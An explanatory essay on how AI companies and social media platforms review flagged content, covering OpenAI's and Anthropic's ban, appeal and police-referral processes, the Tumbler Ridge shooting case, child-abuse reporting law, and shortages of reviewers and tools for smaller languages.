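AI companies have to review how people use their systems, since some users want help with fraud, abuse or violence. Chatbot conversations are private, so bystanders can't report them the way they report social media posts. Almost every review therefore begins when software flags a conversation.

### From a flag to a ban or a police report

OpenAI sets out the process for ChatGPT in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026):

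1. Automated tools scan conversations and user behaviour. They include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint (its hash) with those of known illegal files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review.
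3. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal.
4. A limited number of cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

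OpenAI tells only the user about most bans, including those for violence. Separately, it may alert parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if the software and a reviewer see possible signs that the teenager is in acute distress.

Reviewing a flagged conversation can be slow. OpenAI notes that a single message may look harmless while a long conversation, or several conversations, reveals a worrying pattern. A reviewer who reads only the flagged message may miss that pattern or mistake a scene from a novel for a real plan.

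Anthropic describes its software in more detail than it describes its reviewers. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers that run alongside each conversation, each built to detect one kind of violation. The classifiers are versions of Claude. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. It can warn users, suspend them or close their accounts. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists specialists in enforcement and threat intelligence among the team responsible. But neither the EU report nor the company's transparency page explains when one of these specialists reads a flagged conversation, or what would lead Anthropic to contact the police.

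### Bans, appeals and reversals

On its *Transparency Hub*, Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It banned 690,000 in the same months of 2025, and Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The 2026 figure may cover more kinds of ban, because the page for early 2025 mentioned only breaches of the usage policy, whereas the current one also mentions the terms of service and the rules on which regions may use Claude. Many of the 11.4 million bans may therefore be unrelated to dangerous conversations.

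Appeals have risen too. With Anthropic's figures for late 2025 added, the series runs as follows:

| Period | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Appeals succeeded about three times as often in the latest period. Anthropic may have wrongly banned more people or become more willing to reverse bans, and the totals fit either explanation.

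These figures give an idea of how much human review is feasible. If each appeal took five minutes to review, 398,000 appeals in six months would require about 30 reviewers working six productive hours a day, seven days a week. Spending five minutes reviewing every ban before it took effect would require about 875 reviewers. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its review team, but software probably issues most of the bans on its own.

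OpenAI publishes less. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests in the first half of 2026: 620 for user data other than content, 146 for content and 28 in emergencies. It gives no totals for cases that OpenAI itself took to the police, or for flags, bans and appeals.

OpenAI's European reports contain more data, but its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows why they are hard to use. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and can count several actions for one piece of content. It gives median response times in hours and rounds anything from one to 30 minutes down to zero. Even exact figures would include the time a case spent waiting.

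The table summarises what the two companies' transparency pages disclose about their services worldwide for the first half of 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | No | No |
| Accounts banned | No | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | No | 398,000 |
| Bans reversed | No | 42,000 |
| Child abuse reports to the US clearing house | 126,597 | 15,079 |
| Reports to police about threats of violence | No | No |
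| Number of reviewers | No | No |
| Review time per case | No | No |
| Reviewers' languages | No | No |

OpenAI called its reviewers "a small team" in a 2025 blog post quoted in Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. The company asks European authorities to send official letters in English and otherwise uses internal translation tools, according to its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page. That rule does not cover users' conversations. ChatGPT's search feature alone has about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU, who presumably write in all of the EU's languages.

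European law may not require OpenAI to publish the number or linguistic expertise of its moderators. The European Commission put ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and the Act's duty to publish this information is worded for very large platforms.

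Users can also report harmful answers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested this in September 2025 by submitting 20 reports from an account in the name of a 13-year-old girl in Dublin. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of them, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The sample is small, and somebody may have read the reports without replying.

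### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

She had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. OpenAI said that the flag came from systems that look for "misuses of our models in furtherance of violent activities", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to refer the account to the police. They decided that she had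 broken the rules, and OpenAI banned the account.

The Decoder reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed alerting the police about a user who later became the suspect in a Canadian school shooting, and that management decided against it. OpenAI's standard for alerting police at the time was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", according to AM 920 The Answer's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. The company said it had seen no credible and imminent planning. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities had released her name.

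The plaintiffs and OpenAI dispute who made the decision. Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that people who were at the school filed 30 lawsuits on 2 September, adding to seven that families filed in April. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that Chris Lehane's department, which is responsible for public relations, overruled the team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the decision and said the investigators report to Kwon himself. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued the company in California.

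By the plaintiffs' account, the reviewers who knew the case best had no authority to act on it, while by OpenAI's, its staff applied a standard that these conversations did not meet. On either account, the software flagged the conversations and people discussed them at length, so a larger team would probably have made no difference.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The province's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, reports. By then the company had announced several changes:

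- A case can now meet the standard for referral even if the user never mentions a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account under the new criteria.
- OpenAI promised a direct line to Canadian police.
- It also promised to get better at detecting banned users who come back, and to reassess from time to time the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.
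- In March it agreed to re-examine past cases under the new criteria, according to CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*

The last promise may matter more than it seems. O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so OpenAI may have relaxed its standard before the shooting. A new standard doesn't help with an old case unless somebody reopens it, and a team busy with new flags has little time to do that.

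### Should companies report more threats?

Someone planning an attack may never type all the details into a chatbot, and the company may be the only one to have seen any warning. A needless police visit is unpleasant, but a missed attack can kill people, so weighing the two harms, as in the rule for sending cases to a reviewer, would justify a referral even when the chance of violence is small. Some critics also question who should decide. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people checking these safety systems are those who profit from them. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill University objects that American companies make these decisions alone while Canadians live with the consequences.

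The main objection to compulsory reporting is privacy. In BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, compares it to asking Google to monitor people's emails and report on them. Al-Sibai describes how many users resented the existing practice when OpenAI disclosed it in 2025. People who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop telling it about violent thoughts, and then it cannot steer them towards help.

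Weak reports also do harm. A reviewer sees fragments of text without knowing the person's circumstances, as CIGI points out, and the police who receive the report start with little more. OpenAI has argued that too many referrals could distress young people, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, the law firm that represents the families. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told paNOW that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable". Laidlaw also expects a legal minimum to differ little from the policy OpenAI already had, CKOM reports.

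How much a lower reporting standard would burden police depends on how many cases fall just short of the current one, which only OpenAI knows. Suppose Canadian police received 5,000 more reports a year and each took four hours to check. That would be 20,000 hours of work, or about 12 full-time officers, which seems reasonable for preventing even one attack. With 500,000 more reports, the checks would take about 1,200 officers away from other work. Without OpenAI's data, neither side can show which figure is closer.

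The Government of Canada (2026) introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. It covers chatbots as well as social media. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, companies would have to publish any procedure they have for alerting the police to serious risks, and how often they use it. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* explains that this transparency duty would not force companies to report a threat. Requiring disclosure before requiring reports seems sensible, since the published figures would show how burdensome a compulsory reporting standard might be. But the figures would leave out the cases that companies did not refer to the police, which raise the hardest question.

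### When reporting is compulsory

A legal duty to report can burden the people who receive the reports, as it does with child sexual abuse material. US law requires online companies to report such material when they become aware of it, but not to search for it. The reports go to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) set up in 1998 to collect them from companies and the public, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. NCMEC passes them on to police forces around the world. A company can be fined for failing to report but faces no penalty for reporting too much.

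The CyberTipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the drop came from a change that lets companies combine many copies of the same viral image in one report. AI companies send a small but growing share of reports. OpenAI sent 126,597 in the first half of 2026, and a full year at that rate would equal about 1.2% of the 2024 total. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or image, so its count overstates the number of separate cases. Anthropic reported 613 items in the first half of 2025 and sent 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026. Of those reports, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued.

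In 2022, NCMEC judged that about half of companies' reports contained enough information for investigators to act on. A 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, based on interviews with police, companies and NCMEC staff, cited estimates that 5% to 8% of US reports lead to an arrest. The officers interviewed had the most difficulty with triage, because two reports can look alike even when one leads to a child who is being abused now and the other to someone who forwarded an old image in disgust.

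AI companies have added to the unusable reports. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data it had collected to train AI models. Amazon reported them to NCMEC but did not say where they came from, so NCMEC could not act on them.

Whether an employee has looked at a file can also affect whether police need a warrant to open it. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If an employee has already opened an image, an officer can generally view it without a warrant because doing so reveals nothing new. If only software has examined the image, an officer who opens it may be conducting a new search. The same is true of an analyst at NCMEC, because a federal appeals court held in 2016 that the organisation is part of the government or acts on its behalf.

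The leading case, *United States v. Wilson* (2021), involved Google. Its staff had viewed and labelled certain abuse images, and its software later found four files with matching hashes attached to a user's email. Google reported the files without anyone opening the user's copies. A government agent then opened them without a warrant, which the appeals court for California and eight other western states ruled unconstitutional. Appeals courts for other regions had allowed similar searches in 2018 and 2020, reasoning that a hash match leaves almost no doubt about what a file contains. This reasoning hardly applies to images that a classifier flags as new, because nobody has seen them before.

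In the western states, police can therefore avoid applying for a warrant if someone at the company has already spent a few seconds reviewing an item. Opening all 126,226 items that OpenAI reported in six months, at 30 seconds each, would take about 1,050 hours, which is less than two full-time reviewers would work in that period. Having to look at the images is a heavier burden than the time it takes. Congress could not easily order companies to review the items, because a court might then treat their employees as government agents, who would need a warrant themselves.

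## How language divides the pool of reviewers

Any trained reviewer can recognise what a reported image of abuse shows, but only someone who reads the language can review a written threat. A team can share one queue only if whoever is free can take the next item. At a company that operates in many languages, English-speaking reviewers may therefore have nothing to do while a backlog builds up in Tamil.

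### What a reviewer has to know

Reviewers often need to know more than the standard form of a language. The Burmese word *kalar*, for example, has harmless origins and forms part of everyday terms, including one for chickpeas, but nationalists in Myanmar also use it as a slur against Muslims. Facebook said in 2017 that it had decided to remove the word only when people used it to attack someone, and admitted that it had trouble telling the two uses apart. To do that, a reviewer has to know Myanmar's politics as well as Burmese.

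Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025), in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, studied Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. They interviewed moderators, users and technology company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users. Companies often assigned moderators posts from the whole region around their own country. Words can change meaning between Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, and moderators judging dialects other than their own made many errors. Some moderators received English posts from all over the world, whether or not they knew anything about the places involved. The number of reviewers who can properly judge a given post may therefore be smaller than the number listed for its language.

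Some users posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because they found that Quechua posts often went unmoderated. Others disguised their posts by changing letters, replacing words with emoji or avoiding certain words, and a reviewer who doesn't follow local slang may miss these codes. The Tanzanian platform JamiiForums assigns moderators to content in their native language. Its users were largely satisfied, but Elswah and colleagues leave open whether a much larger platform could do the same. Doing so would divide the reviewers into even smaller groups.

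### Getting a post to someone who can read it

Before a post can reach the right reviewer, software has to guess its language. This is harder when the post is only three words long, or when the writer uses the Latin alphabet for a language that has its own script, as many people do in informal writing.

Errors in identifying a post's language do the most damage in small languages. Suppose a platform flags a million English posts and 1,000 Estonian ones, and its software mistakes 0.1% of the English posts for Estonian. The Estonian reviewers then receive 1,000 English posts, about as many as they receive in Estonian. If the software also mistakes 10% of the Estonian posts for English, 100 of them go to people who probably can't read them, and nobody is likely to notice the error among a million English posts.

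When the software can't guess an item's language, YouTube sends the item to its "agnostic" reviewers, according to the *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* by INACH, a network of groups that oppose online hate. These reviewers mainly handle content that can be judged without knowing a language, such as adult images, so they may not know the item's language.

For years, most phones in Myanmar used a font called Zawgyi, which stores Burmese letters differently from Unicode, the international standard. Text written in one system appears partly garbled in software built for the other, so a filter could miss a slur that any Burmese reader would recognise. Facebook only began converting between the two systems automatically in 2019.

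Many posts also mix languages, such as Tamil with English or Quechua with Spanish. Software that assigns each post a single language may send it to a reviewer who reads only one of the two and may miss a threat written in the other. The platform needs a reviewer who reads both, so it has to staff a common mixture like another small language. The EU's 24 official languages alone form 276 possible pairs, although people regularly mix only a few of them.

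### The cost of splitting a team

A common rule of thumb for staffing a queue is

staff = load + √load

The load is the number of reviewers the incoming work would keep fully busy. The square root is spare capacity for busy moments. It grows more slowly than the load because random peaks and troughs partly cancel out in a large stream of work. A load of 100 typically varies by about 10, or 10%, while a load of 4 varies by about 2, or 50%.

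The table compares a single pool of reviewers to 25 equal language teams that together handle the same total work. The waiting figures assume random arrivals and moderately variable review times (c² = 1).

| | One pool | 25 language teams |
|---|---|---|
| Load | 100 | 4 per team |
| Reviewers needed | 110 | 6 per team, 150 in total |
| Utilisation | 91% | 67% |
| Share of items that have to wait | 24% | 28% |

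The split requires 40 more people for slightly worse service. In general, dividing a pool into k equal teams multiplies the spare capacity it needs by √k. Here, that capacity rises fivefold, from 10 people to 50.

If the company keeps its 110 reviewers and splits them among the 25 languages, ten teams can have five people and the other 15 only four. Each language has a load of 4, enough to keep four people constantly busy, so waits in those 15 languages grow without limit. Average utilisation across the company would still be 91%, which would hide the problem.

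Sudden surges also strain a split team more than a single pool. If an election or a riot doubles the work in one language, its load rises from 4 to 8 hours of work per hour, and its six reviewers fall two hours further behind every hour. In a single pool, the same event would raise the load from 100 to 104, which 110 people can handle. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how the company can "quickly redeploy capacity" when demand jumps in one country. That should work for Spanish, which Meta's reviewers cover worldwide, but Meta listed only three reviewers for Estonian, and moving Spanish speakers to the Estonian queue would not help.

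A language with only one reviewer, working 40 hours a week, is uncovered for 76% of the time. If that person works from nine to five on weekdays and posts arrive evenly through the week, a post waits an average of 15 hours before anyone who can read it is at work, and one that arrives on Friday evening waits until Monday.

Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times takes 4.2 people, or about five once holidays and sickness are included. Covering 25 languages around the clock therefore takes about 125 people, even if hardly any posts arrive. If the loads in the table stay constant day and night, the single pool needs 462 employees and the separate teams need 630, at 4.2 employees per position.

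Bilingual reviewers recover some of the capacity lost by splitting reviewers by language, because they can help whichever team is busier. But they can't help both teams at once, and neighbouring countries often have crises at the same time.

### What X and TikTok disclose

In the first round of reports on moderators' languages under the Digital Services Act, some platforms covered only some of the EU's 24 official languages or gave only totals, according to DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023).

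X listed 1,275 people who moderated content worldwide from April to September 2024. It published their primary and secondary languages in two tables. The tables overlap, so the columns below can't be added together.

| Language | Primary | Secondary |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,117 | Not listed |
| German | 69 | 71 |
| French | 67 | 74 |
| Spanish | 15 | 41 |
| Portuguese | 5 | 22 |
| Italian | 1 | 2 |
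| Bulgarian | 1 | 1 |
| Croatian, Greek, Irish, Latvian, Polish | None | 1 each |
| The other 12 official EU languages | None | None |

The last row includes Dutch, Swedish, Romanian, Czech and Hungarian. X had 8.4 million monthly users in the Netherlands, counting people who were not logged in, and 9.1 million in Poland, where one person covered Polish as a secondary language. An earlier X report listed one Dutch speaker, according to *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024) by the Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy, a Danish government body. When only one employee covers a language, coverage can end if that person resigns.

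These tables are now two years old, and Social Media Today reports that X has since lost users in the EU. Some reviewers may also know languages that X did not list.

Countries without reviewers who spoke the local language did not have the longest delays, which suggests that posts did not wait for someone who could read them. X's median time to handle a report of illegal or harmful speech was 0.8 hours in Slovakia, 1.1 in Slovenia and 2.8 in the Netherlands, compared with 5.6 in France, although X had 67 primary French speakers among its reviewers and none for Slovak, Slovenian or Dutch. Some of the reported posts were probably in English. For the rest, people who could not read the language presumably made the decisions, perhaps with machine translation. The shortage of reviewers would then lower the quality of decisions without lengthening the wait, and handling times don't measure quality.

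Appeals may not reveal the software's mistakes in languages with few reviewers. When software removed posts on X for violent speech, users appealed 4.6% to 5.8% of the removals in English, French, German, Spanish and Portuguese, the only languages with at least five primary speakers on X's team. In the other 16 languages X listed, the rate was never above 2.5%. The software may have made fewer mistakes in those languages, but people may also be less willing to appeal in a language they think nobody at the company reads.

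TikTok employs more people in small languages. This table combines the Danish comparison with figures from INACH and from Kroet (2024), *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*.

| Language | October–December 2023 | January–June 2024 | July–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 7 | 6 | 17 |
| Latvian | 10 | 10 | 22 |
| Lithuanian | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Croatian | 17 | 8 | 29 |
| Irish | 0 | 0 | None listed |
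| Maltese | 0 | 0 | None listed |

Six Estonian speakers each working 40 hours a week provide an average of 1.4 people on duty around the clock, before accounting for holidays. The eight Croatian moderators also reviewed Serbian posts. TikTok could still claim to cover "at least one official language" of every EU member state because English is an official language of Ireland and Malta.

TikTok's moderator numbers for some languages more than doubled within a few months, possibly because it hired people or changed how it counted them. The Danish researchers warn that some platforms count a moderator once for every language they speak. TikTok's total EU moderation staff has since fallen from 6,354 in the first half of 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today, and these small language teams may have shrunk too.

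### Moderators compared with the amount of content

A count of moderators means little unless we also know how much content they have to cover. Tonneau and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*. They averaged the moderator numbers that six platforms gave in reports published between summer 2023 and autumn 2024, and counted any EU language missing from a platform's reports as having no moderators.

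The platforms don't publish how much people post in each language, so the researchers estimated it. For X they used 375 million tweets from a single day, and for YouTube a random sample of about 26,000 videos. Software identified the languages, and the researchers corrected its estimates using labels from native speakers. They repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamplings of the data to measure the uncertainty.

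YouTube, Meta and TikTok had at least some moderators for nearly every official EU language. The other three platforms had large gaps:

| Platform | EU users without a moderator for their national language | Share of the platform's EU users |
|---|---|---|
| X | 16 million | 14% |
| LinkedIn | 8 million | 16% |
| Snapchat | 7 million | 7% |

In countries where X had no moderator for an official language, an average of 31% of tweets were in that language, which is a large share to leave to moderators who can't read them. Many people there evidently post in other languages, so the number of users overstates how many have none of their posts covered.

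A language that has moderators may still get little coverage. X had similar numbers of moderators for Italian and Bulgarian, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian. Relative to the volume of posts, Portuguese had 9% as many moderators as English, and Arabic and Spanish had about 7% each. The Media Leader's *Social platforms’ ‘language blind spots’ in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that X had 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English. At 7% of that rate, each Spanish-speaking moderator would be responsible for about 530,000 posts a day.

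On YouTube, most other European languages had more moderators per video than English did, with Spanish and Portuguese the main exceptions. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of English's staffing on YouTube, compared with 7.5% on X. A large company can evidently spread its reviewers more evenly across languages than X does, although YouTube also has far more reviewers.

English is only a baseline for comparison, and it may be understaffed too. The study measures all content, but reviewers need to see only the harmful part, which may be larger in some languages than in others. The tweets come from a single day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company and roughly a year before the first moderator counts. The sample of 26,000 videos contains few in any small language. If X's English-speaking reviewers also spend time on cases in Dutch or Polish, the advantage of English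 is smaller than it looks.

These errors would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than ten to one. A later audit of hate speech on the same platform, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), estimated that reported staffing could cover about 1% of hateful tweets in Spanish and 25% in German.

The EU's public database of the reasons platforms give for moderation decisions has no language-specific data, according to *Trading nuance for scale?*, which analysed 439 million entries. Outsiders therefore can't use it to count the decisions a platform made in Estonian, for example.

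### Content that needs no language

Platforms reply that reviewing much of their content requires no language skill. Meta, which gives nudity as an example, had about 4,600 "language agnostic" reviewers worldwide for such material in 2025. YouTube listed 5,747, more than it had for English. TikTok's equivalent group grew from 413 to 1,508 in early 2024, while its English, French and German teams shrank.

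It is sensible to take images out of the language queues when reviewers can judge them without knowing the language, because this recovers the benefits of a single pool. A reviewer in any country can judge a naked photograph at any hour, and reviewers in the language queues have more time for text. A count of reviewers by language therefore leaves out some of the people who review a country's posts.

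But software already handles most of the content that a reviewer could judge without knowing a particular language. The table covers what Meta removed from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025.

| Category | Posts removed | Share removed by software |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% |
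| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% |

Judging posts in the last three categories usually depends on words and context. These categories made up 12% of all removals but half of the removals that software did not make. The posts left for people are therefore much more likely to require understanding the language than content as a whole, so the platforms' reply is weakest for the posts that reach a reviewer. The figures cover only removals, and some hateful posts are images that anyone could recognise, though an image may carry a caption or a symbol that has meaning in only one country.

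For posts that do depend on language, Meta listed 635 reviewers for German across Facebook and Instagram in that period, 23 for Danish, three each for Estonian and Latvian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Even so, it restored 6.3% of the Irish-language posts that its software had removed from Facebook. Either people not listed as knowing Irish reviewed those posts, or reviewing them didn't require Irish. Meta has since cut its EU moderation staff from about 7,700 to 5,900, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks (2026).

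### Facebook in Myanmar

The best-known failure of language coverage was in Myanmar, where mobile internet use grew very quickly after 2013 and many people used Facebook as their main source of news. In July 2014, a false accusation of rape against a Muslim man spread on Facebook and helped start riots in Mandalay in which two people died.

Reuters reported in August 2018 that only two people who reviewed posts for Facebook in early 2015 could speak Burmese. Even if their shifts never overlapped, two people working 40 hours each would have covered less than half of the week. Before then, most reviewers of Burmese posts had worked in English.

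In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing people and burning villages that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. That September, messages on Facebook Messenger warned Buddhists of an imminent Muslim attack and Muslims of a Buddhist one. Local civil society groups noticed the messages and alerted Facebook. When Mark Zuckerberg later credited the company's "systems" with detecting them, the groups replied in an open letter that they had been the system, and that the messages had circulated for days.

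By June 2018, about 60 people were reviewing Facebook content from Myanmar, most of them for a contractor in Malaysia. Facebook had around 18 million users in the country, or 300,000 for each reviewer. If the reviewers' shifts were spread evenly over the week, about 14 would be on duty at a time. Facebook said it had hired nearly 100 Burmese speakers by November. That month, it accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence. UN-appointed investigators had called its response "slow and ineffective".

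No one can say how many lives more reviewers would have saved. The army carried out the violence, and *The New York Times* reported in October 2018 that military personnel had also run hidden Facebook accounts to spread hatred. Investigators might have found these accounts without reading every post. Hiring reviewers also did not solve the problem by itself. When about 60 reviewers were at work, Reuters still found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims, some up to six years old.

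Reviewers can only act on posts that reach them. Of the hate speech Facebook removed in Myanmar in the last quarter of 2017, it found 13% before users reported it. By the second quarter of 2018, that share had risen to 52%. Facebook's detection software learns partly from reviewers' past decisions, so it has very few examples to train on in a language with two reviewers. Facebook therefore needed Burmese speakers both to judge the posts in the queue and to help its software find the others.

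## Whether translation and AI models can replace reviewers who know the language

Hiring reviewers for every language is expensive, so platforms look for alternatives. A reviewer can read a machine translation, an AI model can judge the original post, or users who speak the language can do some of the work for free. All three options are weakest in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or labelled data for training models. Some of these languages are widely spoken, such as Tamil, which has about 80 million speakers.

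### Reviewing a machine translation

If software translates every post into English, any English-speaking reviewer can review any post, and the platform can again use a single queue. Moderators in Elswah and colleagues' Tamil study had to review posts that software had translated into English, without being told the original language. An employee of one social media company said it sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. In other cases, Iyer (2025) reports in *Lost in Translation*, moderators who don't know the language have to translate the post themselves.

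A reviewer who doesn't know the original language can't allow for the mistakes that software typically makes with it. Reviewers also have little time to check a translation that seems odd. Moderators told Elswah and colleagues that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves about 30 to 40 seconds for each in an eight-hour day.

Lien and Vishwanath, in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* (2025), tested how much translation changes people's verdicts. They used four short Mandarin posts that Facebook had flagged as borderline, taking both the posts and their Google Translate versions from a leaked Facebook document. In online surveys, 274 people in the United States judged the English versions and 100 people in Taiwan judged the originals. Both groups also judged five harmless sentences, such as a birthday greeting. The researchers excluded anyone who thought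 two or more of these broke the rules, which left 175 English readers and 88 Mandarin readers.

| Google's translation | The researchers' translation | Who saw a violation more often | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Monkey" | "You go die" | Mandarin readers | Yes |
| "thief" | "Devious woman" | Mandarin readers | Yes |
| "When you don't have clothes, you're basically a thug" | "Zhentou, they are hooligans when taking clothes off!" | Mandarin readers | No |
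| "Die loyal fans" | "Dead Chung's fans" | English readers | Yes |

A reviewer who sees only the translation "Monkey" will probably leave the post up unless it looks like a racial insult, but someone who can read the original sees a wish for another person's death. The characters seem to spell out a phrase by sound, and the software translated the one that means "monkey". The last post has the opposite error. Its translation, "Die loyal fans", resembles a threat, but the Chinese phrase commonly means "die-hard fans". The researchers translate it differently, so even fluent readers may disagree about a post this short when they can't see the conversation around it.

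The study doesn't show how much of the difference comes from translation, because the two groups also lived in different countries, where people may have different ideas of what is offensive. Showing a third group the researchers' own English translation would have helped separate these causes. The respondents were ordinary users without a moderator's training, and four borderline posts are far too few to estimate an error rate.

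Translation software has also improved since Facebook produced those versions. A current language model can probably recognise more slang and explain it in a note. But a reviewer who can't read the original can't tell when the note is wrong.

Translating first can also make automated detection worse. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) tested how well models that read both images and text recognise hateful memes in six languages. Translation lowered accuracy in all the models, whatever their size, because it removed context they relied on. A model that can handle the original language at all may do better without a translation.

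### How a model trained mostly on English handles other languages

Platforms used to train a separate classifier for each language and each type of harmful content. Many now take one large multilingual model and train it further on posts that break their rules. Nicholas and Bhatia, in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023), explain why this works even for languages with few examples. Suppose the Turkish words for "rain" and "umbrella" never appear together in a model's training data. If the model has learned that each corresponds to an English word, and that the English words are related, it can connect the Turkish ones. In the same way, a model that has learned to recognise threats from English examples can recognise many Turkish threats.

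The model also applies English associations that don't hold in the other language. For example, a dove suggests peace in English, but the Basque word for dove, *uso*, is often used as a homophobic insult. A model that relies on the English association may leave the insult up.

For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who build language tools or detect harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Most worked at universities or start-ups, and four had worked on safety at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. The experts described several sources of error that more data alone would not remove.

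One problem is the way models split words. Before a model processes a text, software cuts it into pieces, usually according to how often sequences of letters occur. This suits English, where common words stay whole. In Quechua, a single word can express what takes a whole sentence in English. *Rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", consists of *rima-* (speak), *-nqa* (future) and *-kuma* (emphasis). If the software cuts the word in the wrong places, the pieces mean nothing. A Quechua linguist said that results improved a lot with software that split words according to the language's grammar.

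Some older systems also reduce each word to its root before classifying the text. A Tamil researcher gave the example of a word for nipples that is common in sexual harassment. The software reduced it to the word for "sprout" and then ignored it. Large language models don't need this step, so they should avoid this mistake.

Dialects cause a different problem, because the same word can require different labels. In one Tamil-speaking region, *mathikkalla* means "I could not recognise you", and in others it means to neglect someone. Annotators, who label examples for training, therefore disagree about the same post. The usual training methods keep only one answer, so the label effectively depends on which region supplies more annotators.

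Mixed languages are hard for translation tools and AI models because few training texts contain them. Much of the available Tamil text, for example, comes from government documents and classical literature. Young people in Kenya speak Sheng, which mixes Swahili with English and changes quickly. One researcher said that Google Translate handled outdated Sheng better than current Sheng.

Hate speech changes quickly too. Around Kenya's 2007 election, people used *madoadoa* ("spots") to incite violence. By the 2022 election, they had adopted words from a popular song instead. A model trained on the earlier posts would not have learned to flag those words.

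The interviews don't show how common any of these errors are, and the experts mainly discussed models such as mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which are much smaller and older than today's. Newer models were trained on far more text in most languages. They probably make fewer of the errors that come from grammar, but their training data still doesn't include slang that appeared last month.

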